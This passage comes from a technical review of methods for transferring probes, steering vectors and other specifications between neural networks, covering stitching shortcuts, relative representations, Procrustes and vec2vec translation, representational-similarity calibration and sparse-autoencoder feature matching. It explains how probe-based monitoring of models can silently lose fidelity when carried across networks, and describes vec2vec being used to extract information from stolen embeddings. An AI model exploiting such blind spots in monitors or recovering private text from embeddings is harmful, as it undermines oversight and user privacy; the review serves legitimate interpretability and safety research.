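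With the other three methods, the score of the network that relied on coloured pixels fell quickly to chance as the stitch moved deeper. The four sources also ranked in a sensible order, with the pixel network's score dropping most sharply and SimCLR's next. Results were similar for other designs and larger pictures.

A second experiment tested whether the stitching layer learns to use clues that neither network has used. The source had been trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on CIFAR-10, and only the images used for stitching contained the pixels that indicated each image's class. Athanasiadis and colleagues gave each class the pixels of another class and measured how much agreement with the receiver fell. In ordinary stitching, all four methods depended on the pixels. This is the most direct evidence that stitching layers exploit shortcuts, because swapping the pixels changed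 the stitched network's predictions. In invariance-aware stitching, the effect was much smaller and often close to zero. Some of it remained in small vision transformers, mainly when the targets were the receiver's output probabilities. Direct matching removed it best there, but gave lower similarity scores overall.

Another experiment compared robust networks, which are trained on pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes, with non-robust ones. Ordinary stitching rates the two kinds as similar, but invariance-aware stitching finds clear differences between them. It also rates pairs of robust networks as more similar than any other pairing.

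A low score from this method does not prove that two networks differ. When a large vision transformer was stitched to itself, the identity was a perfect map, but training on output probabilities did not find it. Athanasiadis and colleagues count this check as failed. There is no independent measure of how similar two networks really are, so the researchers could judge the method only by whether its results agreed with common sense. All the experiments used image classifiers.

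### Which failures the repairs cover

Direct matching, FuLA and the invariance-aware versions of either use the receiver's own response to the same input as the target, which rules out some of the failures that Smith and colleagues found. Shifted labels have no effect because the labels aren't used. Clustered noise is ruled out because a noise vector has no input x, and so no φ_A(x) to match. With photographs and the birdsong network, a faithful map would reproduce the receiver's own performance on photographs, which was 6.6%, and the stitched network could reach 88.4% only because T wasn't required to be faithful.

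Pairing each input with itself is essential here, and leaving out labels is not enough. Smith and colleagues also joined the encoder of an autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing to the decoder of one trained on digits. In one version, they used no labels and paired clothing with digits to minimize the total distance between their vectors. The decoder then turned pictures of clothes into recognizable digits.

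A source that relies on a different clue is harder to detect, and invariance-aware stitching is the only method compared here that detects it reliably. None of the scores covers the person in the background of the cat and dog photographs, although FuLA and direct matching penalize that error during fitting.

One could adapt the constructed inputs to check the distinction made by a particular specification u. One would search for an input x′ that B represents like x but for which u(φ_A(x′)) differs from u(φ_A(x)). If B represents x and x′ with identical vectors, no map from B can preserve that distinction. Many of the pairs found this way would probably look like noise and never occur in use, so it would make sense to restrict the search to realistic inputs.

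## Maps fitted without task labels

In the controlled experiments, training T on task labels let it take shortcuts. Several methods fit a map without labels. Most need a set of inputs that both networks have processed, but a few need only two unrelated collections of vectors. The resulting maps preserve broad distinctions, such as the topic of a text, fairly well. The few tests of finer distinctions show much larger losses, which may not be visible in the usual scores.

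### Describing an input by its similarity to anchors

One method fits no map at all. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. With anchors a₁, …, a_k, network A's relative representation of an input x is

r_A(x) = (cos(φ_A(x), φ_A(a₁)), …, cos(φ_A(x), φ_A(a_k))),

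where cos(h, a) = h · a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖). Network B's version, r_B(x), uses B's own vectors for the same inputs.

Suppose A represents x as (1, 0) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so their cosines equal their dot products, and r_A(x) = (1, 0.6). If B rotates A's space by 90 degrees, the vectors become (0, 1), (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and r_B(x) is still (1, 0.6). If B instead doubles the first axis of A's space, they become (2, 0), (2, 0) and (1.2, 0.8). The first entry of r_B(x) is still 1, but the second rises to 2.4 / (2 × 1.44) ≈ 0.83.

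In general, the two descriptions agree exactly if φ_A(x) = cQφ_B(x) for every x, where Q is orthogonal and c is a positive number, because Q and c cancel in the cosine. Shifts do not cancel, so adding 1 to every first coordinate in the example would change the second entry to 0.89. However, Moschella and colleagues note that networks often centre their vectors, which removes shifts. Real networks can come fairly close to this condition. Nelson and colleagues found that a rigid map aligned two copies of Pythia almost as well as the best linear map did.

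Carrying a specification this way means defining u on the similarities instead of on A's activations. The carried specification is then u(r_B(x)), with no T to fit. An existing probe on A's activations can't take these similarities as input, so it needs a new version trained on r_A(x). The old probe can label the training inputs using A's activations, so this requires no new human labels.

### What the similarities leave out

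Cosine similarity discards the length of a vector. The vectors (0.2, 0) and (5, 0) have the same relative representation, so a specification that depends on how strongly a feature is present may not be preserved. Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* that the mapping to relative representations therefore has no exact inverse. A mapping that used Euclidean distances to the anchors would have an exact inverse if there were more anchors than dimensions.

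Hüttebräucker and colleagues use an approximate inverse to let separately trained devices communicate without retraining. They use gradient descent to find the vector in A's space whose similarities to A's anchors best match those computed in B. This maps B to A, so an existing probe on A can be applied to the result, although the vector's length is a guess.

The anchors may also miss a direction. Suppose the space has a third axis and both anchors are zero on it. Then (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) have the same relative representation, so any specification defined on the similarities gives the same result for both. Rare features are the most likely to be missed. If a feature occurs in 1 in 1,000 inputs, 300 random anchors have a 74% chance of including no example of it. It would therefore be sensible to add anchors that differ in the property the specification concerns.

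Moschella and colleagues recommend sampling anchors from every class, and warn that using a single anchor, or copies of one, would make the representation collapse. For word vectors, random anchors did about as well as more elaborate choices, while anchors drawn from the most frequent words did somewhat worse. When the image encoder was frozen, accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors. Hüttebräucker and colleagues cluster one network's vectors and average a few inputs from each cluster to make an anchor. They report that this works better than random selection, but averages of large clusters are unlikely to represent a rare distinction.

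### Stitching with relative representations

Moschella and colleagues first compared two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different texts. They described about 20,000 words in both sets with 300 random anchors. A word's closest match in the other set was nearly always the same word. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. But only about five or six of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets.

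Moschella and colleagues then joined the encoder of one autoencoder to the decoder of another with a different seed. They call this zero-shot stitching because joining the parts requires no training, although the decoder must already have been trained on relative representations. With ordinary features, the average squared error was 1.6 for intact networks and 101 for stitched ones. With relative representations, the error nearly tripled, from 2.8 to 8.2, though they describe the stitched reconstructions as almost indistinguishable from the others.

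They trained a classifier on the relative representations from one pretrained encoder, then tested it on those from another. The table shows F1 scores, where a perfect classifier gets 100. The image scores are averages over four encoders and the twelve ways to pair one encoder with another's classifier.

| Task | Classes | Classifier's own encoder | Another encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
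| Amazon reviews, star rating | 5 | 48.9 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-100, broad groups | 20 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.4 | 46.5 |

Scores dropped more on tasks with finer distinctions. On the reviews, stitching ordinary features scored 49.6 for two classes and 19.0 for five, about the same as guessing. Relative representations kept 64% of the classifier's advantage over those baselines on the two-class task and 48% on the five-class star ratings. On images, the score fell by 13 points for the 20 CIFAR-100 groups and by 31 points for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Unfamiliar images can't explain the larger drop, since the encoders had trained on ImageNet and had never seen CIFAR-100.

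On CIFAR-100, scores dropped most when a classifier trained on RexNet was used with other encoders, from 80.2 to between 53 and 60. RexNet was the only encoder whose vectors had more dimensions than there were anchors, and Moschella and colleagues suspect that there were too few anchors. However, a classifier trained on RexNet's full features scored only 82.1, so the similarities to the anchors kept most of the information the task needed. These similarities probably also differed between RexNet and the other encoders.

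The anchors don't have to resemble the task's data. With translated reviews as anchors and a separate encoder for each language, a classifier for English reviews scored 90.1 on English, 82.8 on Spanish, 78.5 on French and 65.7 on Japanese. With parallel sentences from Wikipedia as anchors, it scored 78.5 on Spanish, 70.4 on French and 66.3 on Japanese. This is useful for carrying a specification, because people could choose anchors without collecting examples of the task. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, the approach also works for joining parts of reinforcement learning agents and for aligning brain scans of different people.

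These scores measure retrieval of the same word, reconstruction error, or accuracy on the task the classifier had learned. None of the experiments tested a rare property or one that the classifier didn't need.

### Least-squares and Procrustes maps

The alternative is to keep A's coordinates and calculate T from pairs of vectors that the two networks compute for the same input. Let the columns of X be B's vectors for n inputs, and the columns of Y be A's vectors for the same inputs, with the average subtracted from each set. Least squares minimises ‖MX − Y‖², and the solution is

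M = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹,

provided that the inverse exists. This is direct matching with a linear map.

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis allows only rotations and reflections. Since these preserve length, ‖MX‖ = ‖X‖, and expanding the square gives

‖MX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(MᵀYXᵀ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on M. To make it as large as possible, one writes YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. (This is the singular value decomposition, which standard software computes.) The best orthogonal map is then M = UVᵀ.

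Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues used closed-form maps like these for stitching in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023). The maps' main advantage over relative representations is that the receiver doesn't need special training, so they can join networks trained for other purposes. An existing probe on A can also take the mapped vectors as input.

The number of pairs needed depends mainly on the number of dimensions. An affine map between two 768-dimensional spaces has 590,592 free numbers, and each pair supplies 768 equations, so at least 769 pairs are needed to determine it. With exactly 769, the map would normally fit every pair perfectly, including the noise, and could do badly on new inputs. An orthogonal map has about half as many free numbers and can't stretch the noise, so it should be more reliable when pairs are scarce. If the pairs don't cover some direction,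 neither kind of fit can learn where to map it. The smallest least-squares solution ignores that direction, while Procrustes analysis sends it somewhere arbitrary.

*Latent Functional Maps* (2024) tested orthogonal maps with different numbers of pairs when stitching image encoders on six datasets. Maps calculated directly from the pairs did worse when there were few pairs. The paper's method first uses the geometry of each space to extend the known pairs to many more, then fits an orthogonal map to the larger set. In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) describes two main limitations of this line of work. Pairs are scarce, and nobody knows in advance what type of transformation connects two networks.

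Pairs are seldom scarce for carrying a specification, since anyone who can run both networks gets one from every input.

### A high cosine with poor retrieval

*Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) tested maps fitted to pairs of vectors from different versions of TESSERA, a model that turns satellite observations of a place into a vector. A small nonlinear network translated version 1.1 vectors into version 2, which is otherwise incompatible, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.962 on 1,278 test sites. However, only 28% of the translated vectors were closer to the correct site's version 2 vector than to any other site's. Cosine similarity also did not predict how accurate a classifier would be on the translated vectors.

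The cosine can be high because vectors from one network often have a lot in common. Suppose every vector has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length 0.9 and an individual part of length 0.44 at right angles to it. A map that always returned the shared part would have a cosine of 0.9 with every target, even though it gave every input the same output. The TESSERA map did much better at retrieval than such a map, which could only guess and would find the right site less than 0.1% of the time. Retrieval is also a strict test if some sites have nearly identical vectors.

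The same study compared translating version 1 directly into version 2 with going through version 1.1. The mean squared error was 0.058 for the direct route and 0.087 for the indirect route. On the direct route, a linear map fitted by ridge regression did almost as well as the nonlinear network, with an error of 0.061. A specification translated through successive model versions would therefore probably lose accuracy at each step, and fitting a new map from the latest version to the original would be safer.

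### vec2vec

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, consider a case where pairs are impossible to get. An attacker has stolen a database of text embeddings, vectors that represent whole passages and are used mainly for search. The attacker has neither the passages nor the network that produced the vectors, but can run a different network on similar texts. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate between the two networks' embedding spaces using an unpaired collection of vectors from each.

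Each network has an input adapter, which maps its vectors into a shared space, and an output adapter, which maps back. Between them is a backbone S that both networks share. The map from B to A is

T(h) = out_A(S(in_B(h))),

and the map from A to B uses the other two adapters. All the parts are small nonlinear networks.

Training combines four losses. For the adversarial loss, additional networks called discriminators learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to fool them. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space. This makes the translated vectors look right as a group, but doesn't ensure that each passage gets the right vector. The reconstruction loss requires that a vector sent into the shared space and back to its own network return unchanged. The cycle-consistency loss requires the same after a full translation in each direction:

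average of ‖T′(T(h)) − h‖²,

where T′ is the map from A to B. A fourth loss penalizes changes in the dot products between pairs of vectors. On one pair of networks, vec2vec matched 91% of passages correctly, but 0% without the cycle-consistency loss, the dot-product loss or the discriminators in the shared space.

Even together, these losses can't distinguish the correct map from one that differs from it by a symmetry of the data. Suppose that cats, dogs, trucks and ships, which sat at the four points of the compass in the earlier example, are equally common. A map that turned everything by a further 90 degrees would produce the same collection of vectors with the same dot products, and turning back would restore the originals. Every loss would be as low as for the correct map, but every label would be wrong.

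Real collections of text are probably too irregular for such a complete mix-up, which may be why vec2vec works. A smaller symmetry would be harder to notice. If half of all passages had some feature, independently of their other features, the map could represent passages that have it as lacking it, and vice versa, without raising any of the losses. A detector for the feature would then fire on exactly the passages that lack it, though a few paired examples would reveal the mistake.

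### How well vec2vec works

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million short passages per network from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They tested it on batches of 8,192 other passages and counted how often the translated vector was closest to the target network's vector for the same passage. This top-1 accuracy was between 82% and 100% for all 20 ordered pairs of five networks. The mean cosine was between 0.74 and 0.92. (Their introduction claims up to 0.96, but the highest value in their results is 0.92.)

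Three of the five networks derive from the same language model, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. The results for the other 14 pairs are more impressive, because their vectors matched no better than chance before translation. Jha and colleagues take the results as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that capable networks converge on a shared representation.

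On medical records, which differ a lot from the training passages, top-1 accuracy for those 14 pairs was much lower, between 1% and 60%. For the mapping from Granite to GTE, two of the networks, accuracy fell from 95% on Natural Questions to 8% on the records, while the mean cosine similarity only fell from 0.87 to 0.85. A baseline that averaged over possible matches had an even higher cosine similarity on the records, 0.92, but found almost none of the correct matches.

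Jha and colleagues also tested something very close to a carried specification. To detect a disease in a record, they measured the cosine between the record's vector and the target network's vector for a description of the disease. They counted a record as correct if any of the ten closest descriptions, out of 2,673, applied to it. Accuracy was 76% to 100% with the target networks' own vectors, 9% to 36% with vectors translated from a network with a different base model, and 3% to 20% with untranslated vectors. Translation didn't help in two of the 14 cases.

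A similar test on tweets used 19 broad topics. The target networks chose a correct topic for 24% to 34% of tweets with their own vectors, and for 24% to 37% with translated ones. Translation therefore seems to preserve broad topics but lose most of the information needed to identify a disease. The comparison is imperfect because the medical records were also further from the training data, and the topic detectors performed poorly even without translation.

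Another test applied a published method for recovering text from embeddings to translated vectors of company emails. The method revealed some information about as many as 80% of the emails, as judged by a language model. Any correct information counted, so the result is stronger evidence of a privacy risk than of translation preserving fine distinctions.

Translation to and from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, was weak. Top-1 accuracy was at most 35% into CLIP and 72% out of it, and close to zero for some networks. Training was also unstable, and only 3 of 15 runs between two networks with different base models reached 80% top-1 accuracy within the time allowed. For their main results, Jha and colleagues chose the best of several runs. Each run usually took one to seven days on a GPU.

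### mini-vec2vec

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the adversarial training with a nearly orthogonal linear map. The method centres the vectors, scales them to length 1, and sorts each network's vectors into 20 clusters. It then searches for the matching under which the similarities among one network's clusters best agree with those among the other's. For example, if sport is close to health and far from chemistry in one space, the matching clusters should have the same relationship in the other.

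The matched cluster centres serve as anchors, which give the vectors of both networks relative representations that can be compared. The method pairs each vector of one network with the average of its 50 closest counterparts in the other. Because a single matching is often partly wrong, the method combines 30 matchings. It fits an orthogonal map to the approximate pairs by Procrustes analysis, applies the map, finds new neighbours and refits the map, repeating these steps many times. A final step corrects the map with a larger set of clusters.

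The linear method takes under ten minutes on an ordinary processor and uses 60,000 passages, including those for testing. Its top-1 accuracy was between 96% and 100% on the same 20 ordered pairs of networks, though it occasionally settled on a worse solution between GTR and GTE, with about 90% accuracy. On E5 to GTR, the pair where vec2vec did worst, it reached 96%, compared with 82% for vec2vec. Dar used the published vec2vec figures and did not rerun vec2vec, so the comparison doesn't show whether vec2vec's results replicate.

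A linear map's success suggests that vec2vec's nonlinear networks are mostly unnecessary here. A linear map is also convenient for transferring a linear probe to B, because the probe stays linear on B's centred and rescaled vectors.

The mean cosine was 0.49 to 0.71, lower than for vec2vec despite the better retrieval. Part of the difference comes from centring, which removes the shared component that raises the cosine. Even so, a cosine of 0.5 is far from an exact match, since two vectors of length 1 with that cosine are also a distance of 1 apart. Retrieval succeeds because the cosine with unrelated passages is usually even lower. The error could therefore be large in the direction that a specification depends on, even when retrieval succeeds.

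Retrieval among thousands of passages is a weak test of fine distinctions, because most of the passages differ in many ways at once, and any of those differences can identify the right one. A harder test would use passages that differ only in what the specification is about, such as two reports that are identical except for a statement in one that a transfer was authorised. Dar tested only retrieval on Natural Questions, and did not test rare attributes or unfamiliar kinds of text.

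*Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) provides some further evidence that the geometry of representations can replace paired samples. It aligned networks of identical design, which is an easy case, with an orthogonal map fitted to 1,024 samples without using their pairing. The stitched networks were about as accurate as those joined by a Procrustes map fitted to all 1,024 pairs.

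*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a broader review, notes that unpaired methods for aligning speech with text still lag behind fully supervised ones. Someone who can run both networks can easily collect pairs, which also rule out the reversed features that an unpaired method could miss. For them, the unpaired results are mainly evidence that the two spaces have similar shapes.

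## Similarity measurements across many networks

Unpaired translation can only work if different networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers have measured this similarity directly by comparing dozens of trained networks at a time. Most of these studies are observational and transfer nothing between networks, so they can show that two spaces have similar shapes, but not that a specification would keep its meaning if moved from one to the other.

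### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions are like two sets of shadows of the same world, and a good enough network might recover the same structure from either. If so, Huh and colleagues expect a simple function could translate between two such networks.

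Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that certain networks converge in an idealized world where each event has exactly one picture and one description, and either is enough to identify the event. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and they accept that networks with access to different information can't converge completely.

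Their main measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input x, let N_A(x) be the k other inputs whose vectors are closest to x's in network A, and let N_B(x) be the same for B. The score is the average over x of

|N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k.

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text were more similar to the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. However, the overlap between language and vision models only reached 0.16, which is fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference.

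### Scores that rise with size alone

More capable networks are usually larger, and size alone can raise a similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

Network width affects CKA. Two networks that produced only independent random noise in d dimensions would have a CKA of about d / (n + d) on n inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for 256 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect is smaller, but wider networks still tend to have higher CKA with any other network. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k / (n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and the same 1,024 inputs.

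The other is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing two 12-layer networks this way gives 144 chances of a high score, while comparing two 48-layer networks gives 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation null. They shuffle the inputs of one network, so that pictures go with the wrong captions, then recompute the score for every pair of layers and take the highest. Repeating this hundreds of times shows what scores the same two networks get when there is nothing to match. If c is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, and s is the real score, the calibrated score is

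max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c)).

A CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if c is 0.5, and 0 if c is 0.6 or more.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes figures, which measure how well a rotation aligns the two spaces, come from fewer pairs.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
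|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three measures are global, because they depend on the distances or similarities among all the inputs. Their trends mostly disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. Neighbour overlap is local, and its trend remained. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours. They don't seem to converge on how close the neighbours are, since a version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between very close points showed no agreement above chance for most pairs.

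After calibration, similarity no longer increased with capability, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both global and local measures.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, however, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the missing increase can result from calibrating the highest score over all layers. The highest shuffled score comes from the layers with the highest chance level, but the real similarity may be greatest in different layers, which would make the correction too large. For one family of language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either in the middle or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge globally.

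### Coarse categories and fine detail

Two networks can share nearest neighbours in a small collection yet have little else in common. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may just be the other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 pictures but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million.

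Shi and colleagues point out that part of this fall comes from the measure itself. The ten nearest of 15 million inputs are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stayed about the same. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap.

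Two networks that take the same kind of input did much better. Their overlap remained stable in the larger collections, so the result is less worrying for transferring a specification between language models.

### Relations and distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA is global and compares amounts of similarity, while neighbour overlap is local and compares only which inputs are related. You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) by adding a global measure that ignores distances. It counts how many links two networks' minimum spanning trees share, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs.

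Across the same kinds of model pairs, calibrated tree overlap also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You and colleagues take this as evidence that relations converge globally as well as locally, but the tree measure is mostly local too. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those the trees shared, which would explain the high correlation.

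The second half of the study is more convincing. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(D_A / D_B)| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling each network's distances to a common range. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 6%. By a rough calculation, this is what one would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by something like 15% on average.

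The scores necessarily fell as τ shrank. Their increase with capability also flattened, which suggests that better models agree more about which inputs are related but not much more about exact distances.

### What local agreement would mean for one affine map

Procrustes similarity is the only one of these scores that comes from fitting a map, and that map can't stretch or shear the space. Any conclusion about affine maps in general is therefore an inference. If the same inputs are neighbours in two networks but the larger distances differ, one space may be a bent version of the other. An affine map can't undo a bend, because it multiplies every vector by the same matrix.

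Suppose B places a set of inputs at equal steps along a straight line, and A places the same inputs in the same order at equal steps around a semicircle with its ends at the bottom. Every input has the same neighbours in both networks, and whichever of two distances is longer in A is also longer in B. Suppose also that the specification is height in A's space, which is large for inputs in the middle and small for those at either end. An affine map sends B's line to another straight line, along which height must rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant. The best affine map explains 83% of the variance in A's features but none of the variation in height, so the carried specification gives every input the same value.

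A short piece of the semicircle is nearly straight, so an affine map fitted only to inputs from that piece would work well there. If real networks differ in this way, it would make sense to fit T on inputs close to those the specification is about, or to use different maps for different regions. The bend may be slight between similar networks, since Nelson and colleagues found that one linear map aligned two copies of Pythia fairly well.

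Low similarity doesn't rule out a good affine map either. Stretching some directions lowers CKA and can change many points' neighbours, but an affine map can reverse the stretching.

All these scores are also averages over inputs, so they don't show whether two networks share a particular distinction. Koepke and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a car. Its nearest neighbours in a vision model show cars in the same pose, while its neighbours in a language model are captions about the same model of car. Both networks group cars together, so a specification that detects cars might carry over, but one that depends on pose probably would not, and the average overlap is the same in either case.

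*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection from philosophy, arguing that measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about when several things vary together. For example, on the matched pictures that Smith and colleagues used, a colour network and a shape network would both group the 3s together, although only the shape network had learned to recognize digits.

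### Directions defined by their effect on outputs

One study goes beyond measuring similarity and puts a map to use. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compare directions that are defined by what they do to a network's output. Let g(t) again be a language model's output vector for the word t, whose dot product with the final activations is the word's score. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final activations with respect to those at an earlier layer, averaged over many texts. The word's direction at the earlier layer is then

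v_t = Jᵀ g(t).

Adding a small vector δ to that layer changes the word's score by roughly v_t · δ, so v_t is the direction that raises the score fastest.

They compared these directions for 1,456 words in 207 pairs of language models from different families. They used a form of CKA that corrects for width and compared layers at the same relative depth instead of searching for the best match. These choices avoid both problems that Gröger and colleagues identified. CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The output vectors g(t) alone gave 0.64, so a good part of the agreement doesn't depend on the layers in between.

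The steering test used 56 ordered pairs of models, A and B. For each pair, Murphy and Brostow used Procrustes analysis to fit a rotation from A's directions to B's on 6,000 words, then tested it on 300 other words. They added the rotated direction to B's activations and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. Pushing a model towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They compared these changes with those produced by B's own direction for the same word. The rank correlation was 0.78 at middle layers and 0.72 at late ones, while a rotation fitted to shuffled words produced no correlation. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were about 92% as high.

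If a rotation were enough to relate the activations of networks A and B, the same map could carry both probes and steering vectors between them. If A's activations are M times B's, a probe direction w in A becomes Mᵀw in B, while a steering vector w becomes M⁻¹w. The two results are equal when M is a rotation.

The test compares the carried direction with B's own but does not check whether it has the same effects in B as it had in A. When Murphy and Brostow steered each language model with its own direction for a word, the side effects in different models had a rank correlation of only about 0.45. Even a perfectly translated direction would therefore have had rather different side effects in the two networks. The main tests also used common single words and models that had not been further trained as assistants, so they do not cover goals that take a sentence to state.

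Directions carried over from language models worked better in a vision model trained with text than in image classifiers trained without it. Murphy and Brostow took directions from four language models and added them to one half of a picture inside Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half in 92% of tests, compared with 100% for its own directions. Qwen3-VL had been trained on text paired with images, however. In 19 image classifiers that had never seen text, a carried direction raised the intended class's score by only 23% as much as the classifier's own direction did. Closely related classes also got about two-thirds of that increase, and the intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

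## Matching sparse dictionary features between separately trained networks

The directions that Murphy and Brostow transferred between language models each represented one word. Sparse autoencoders can find directions, called features, for many other properties without anyone listing those properties beforehand. Researchers have tried to connect networks by matching these features one at a time. Many features have a close match in another language model. But a specification may depend on one particular feature, and that feature may have no close match even in a second dictionary trained on the same network.

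### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a network's activation vector h and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each position in z is a feature, and the number there is the feature's activation. The SAE then rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, so ĥ is a constant vector plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. The columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises the average of

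‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z),

where R penalizes activity and α sets the weight of the penalty.

The function σ makes most of the entries zero. In the simplest version, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty R(z) is the sum of the activations. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for that feature.

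A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. SAE features tend to be more specific, and a language model can often write a short description of one after reading the texts that activate it. A specification could then name a feature and require it to stay off. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many researchers hope to list every feature in a model, which might let them check that the model will never lie.

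Named features also seem easy to transfer between networks. Let a_i(x) be the activation of feature i in A's dictionary on input x, and b_j(x) that of feature j in B's. If the two features are matched, one can use b_j(x) in place of a_i(x) without fitting a map between the activation vectors.

### Pairing features by correlation

The directions in two dictionaries can't be compared directly if the networks use different coordinates. However, both networks can process the same text. The usual method runs them on the same tokens, records every feature's activation on every token, and pairs each of A's features with the feature of B that correlates with it best:

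ρ_i = max over j of corr(a_i, b_j).

A fairly high correlation still leaves room for a lot of disagreement. Suppose A's feature is active on 1% of tokens, and its partner is active on those tokens and on another 1%. If every activation is either 0 or 1, the covariance is 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0098. The variances are 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so the correlation is

0.0098 / √(0.0099 × 0.0196) ≈ 0.70,

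although half of the partner's firings are on other tokens. A detector that read the partner would miss nothing, but half of its alarms would be false. The correlation would also be about 0.70 if the partner fired on only half of the right tokens and nowhere else, so the number doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses.

If a rare feature's partner fires on every token where the feature fires and on some others, the square of their correlation is roughly the share of the partner's firings that coincide with the feature's. Even with a correlation of 0.95, about one in ten of the partner's firings would be on tokens where the feature doesn't fire.

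Real activations also vary in strength. Two features that fire on exactly the same tokens can have a low correlation if one is strongest where the other is weakest. A feature that always fires at half the strength of its match has a correlation of 1 with it, but a detector that uses a fixed threshold on one would need a different threshold for the other.

### Pythia matched with Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two language models with very different designs. Pythia-160M is a transformer, which has direct access to earlier tokens, while Mamba-130M keeps a running summary of the text that it updates at each token. Both models were trained on the same dataset and use the same tokenizer.

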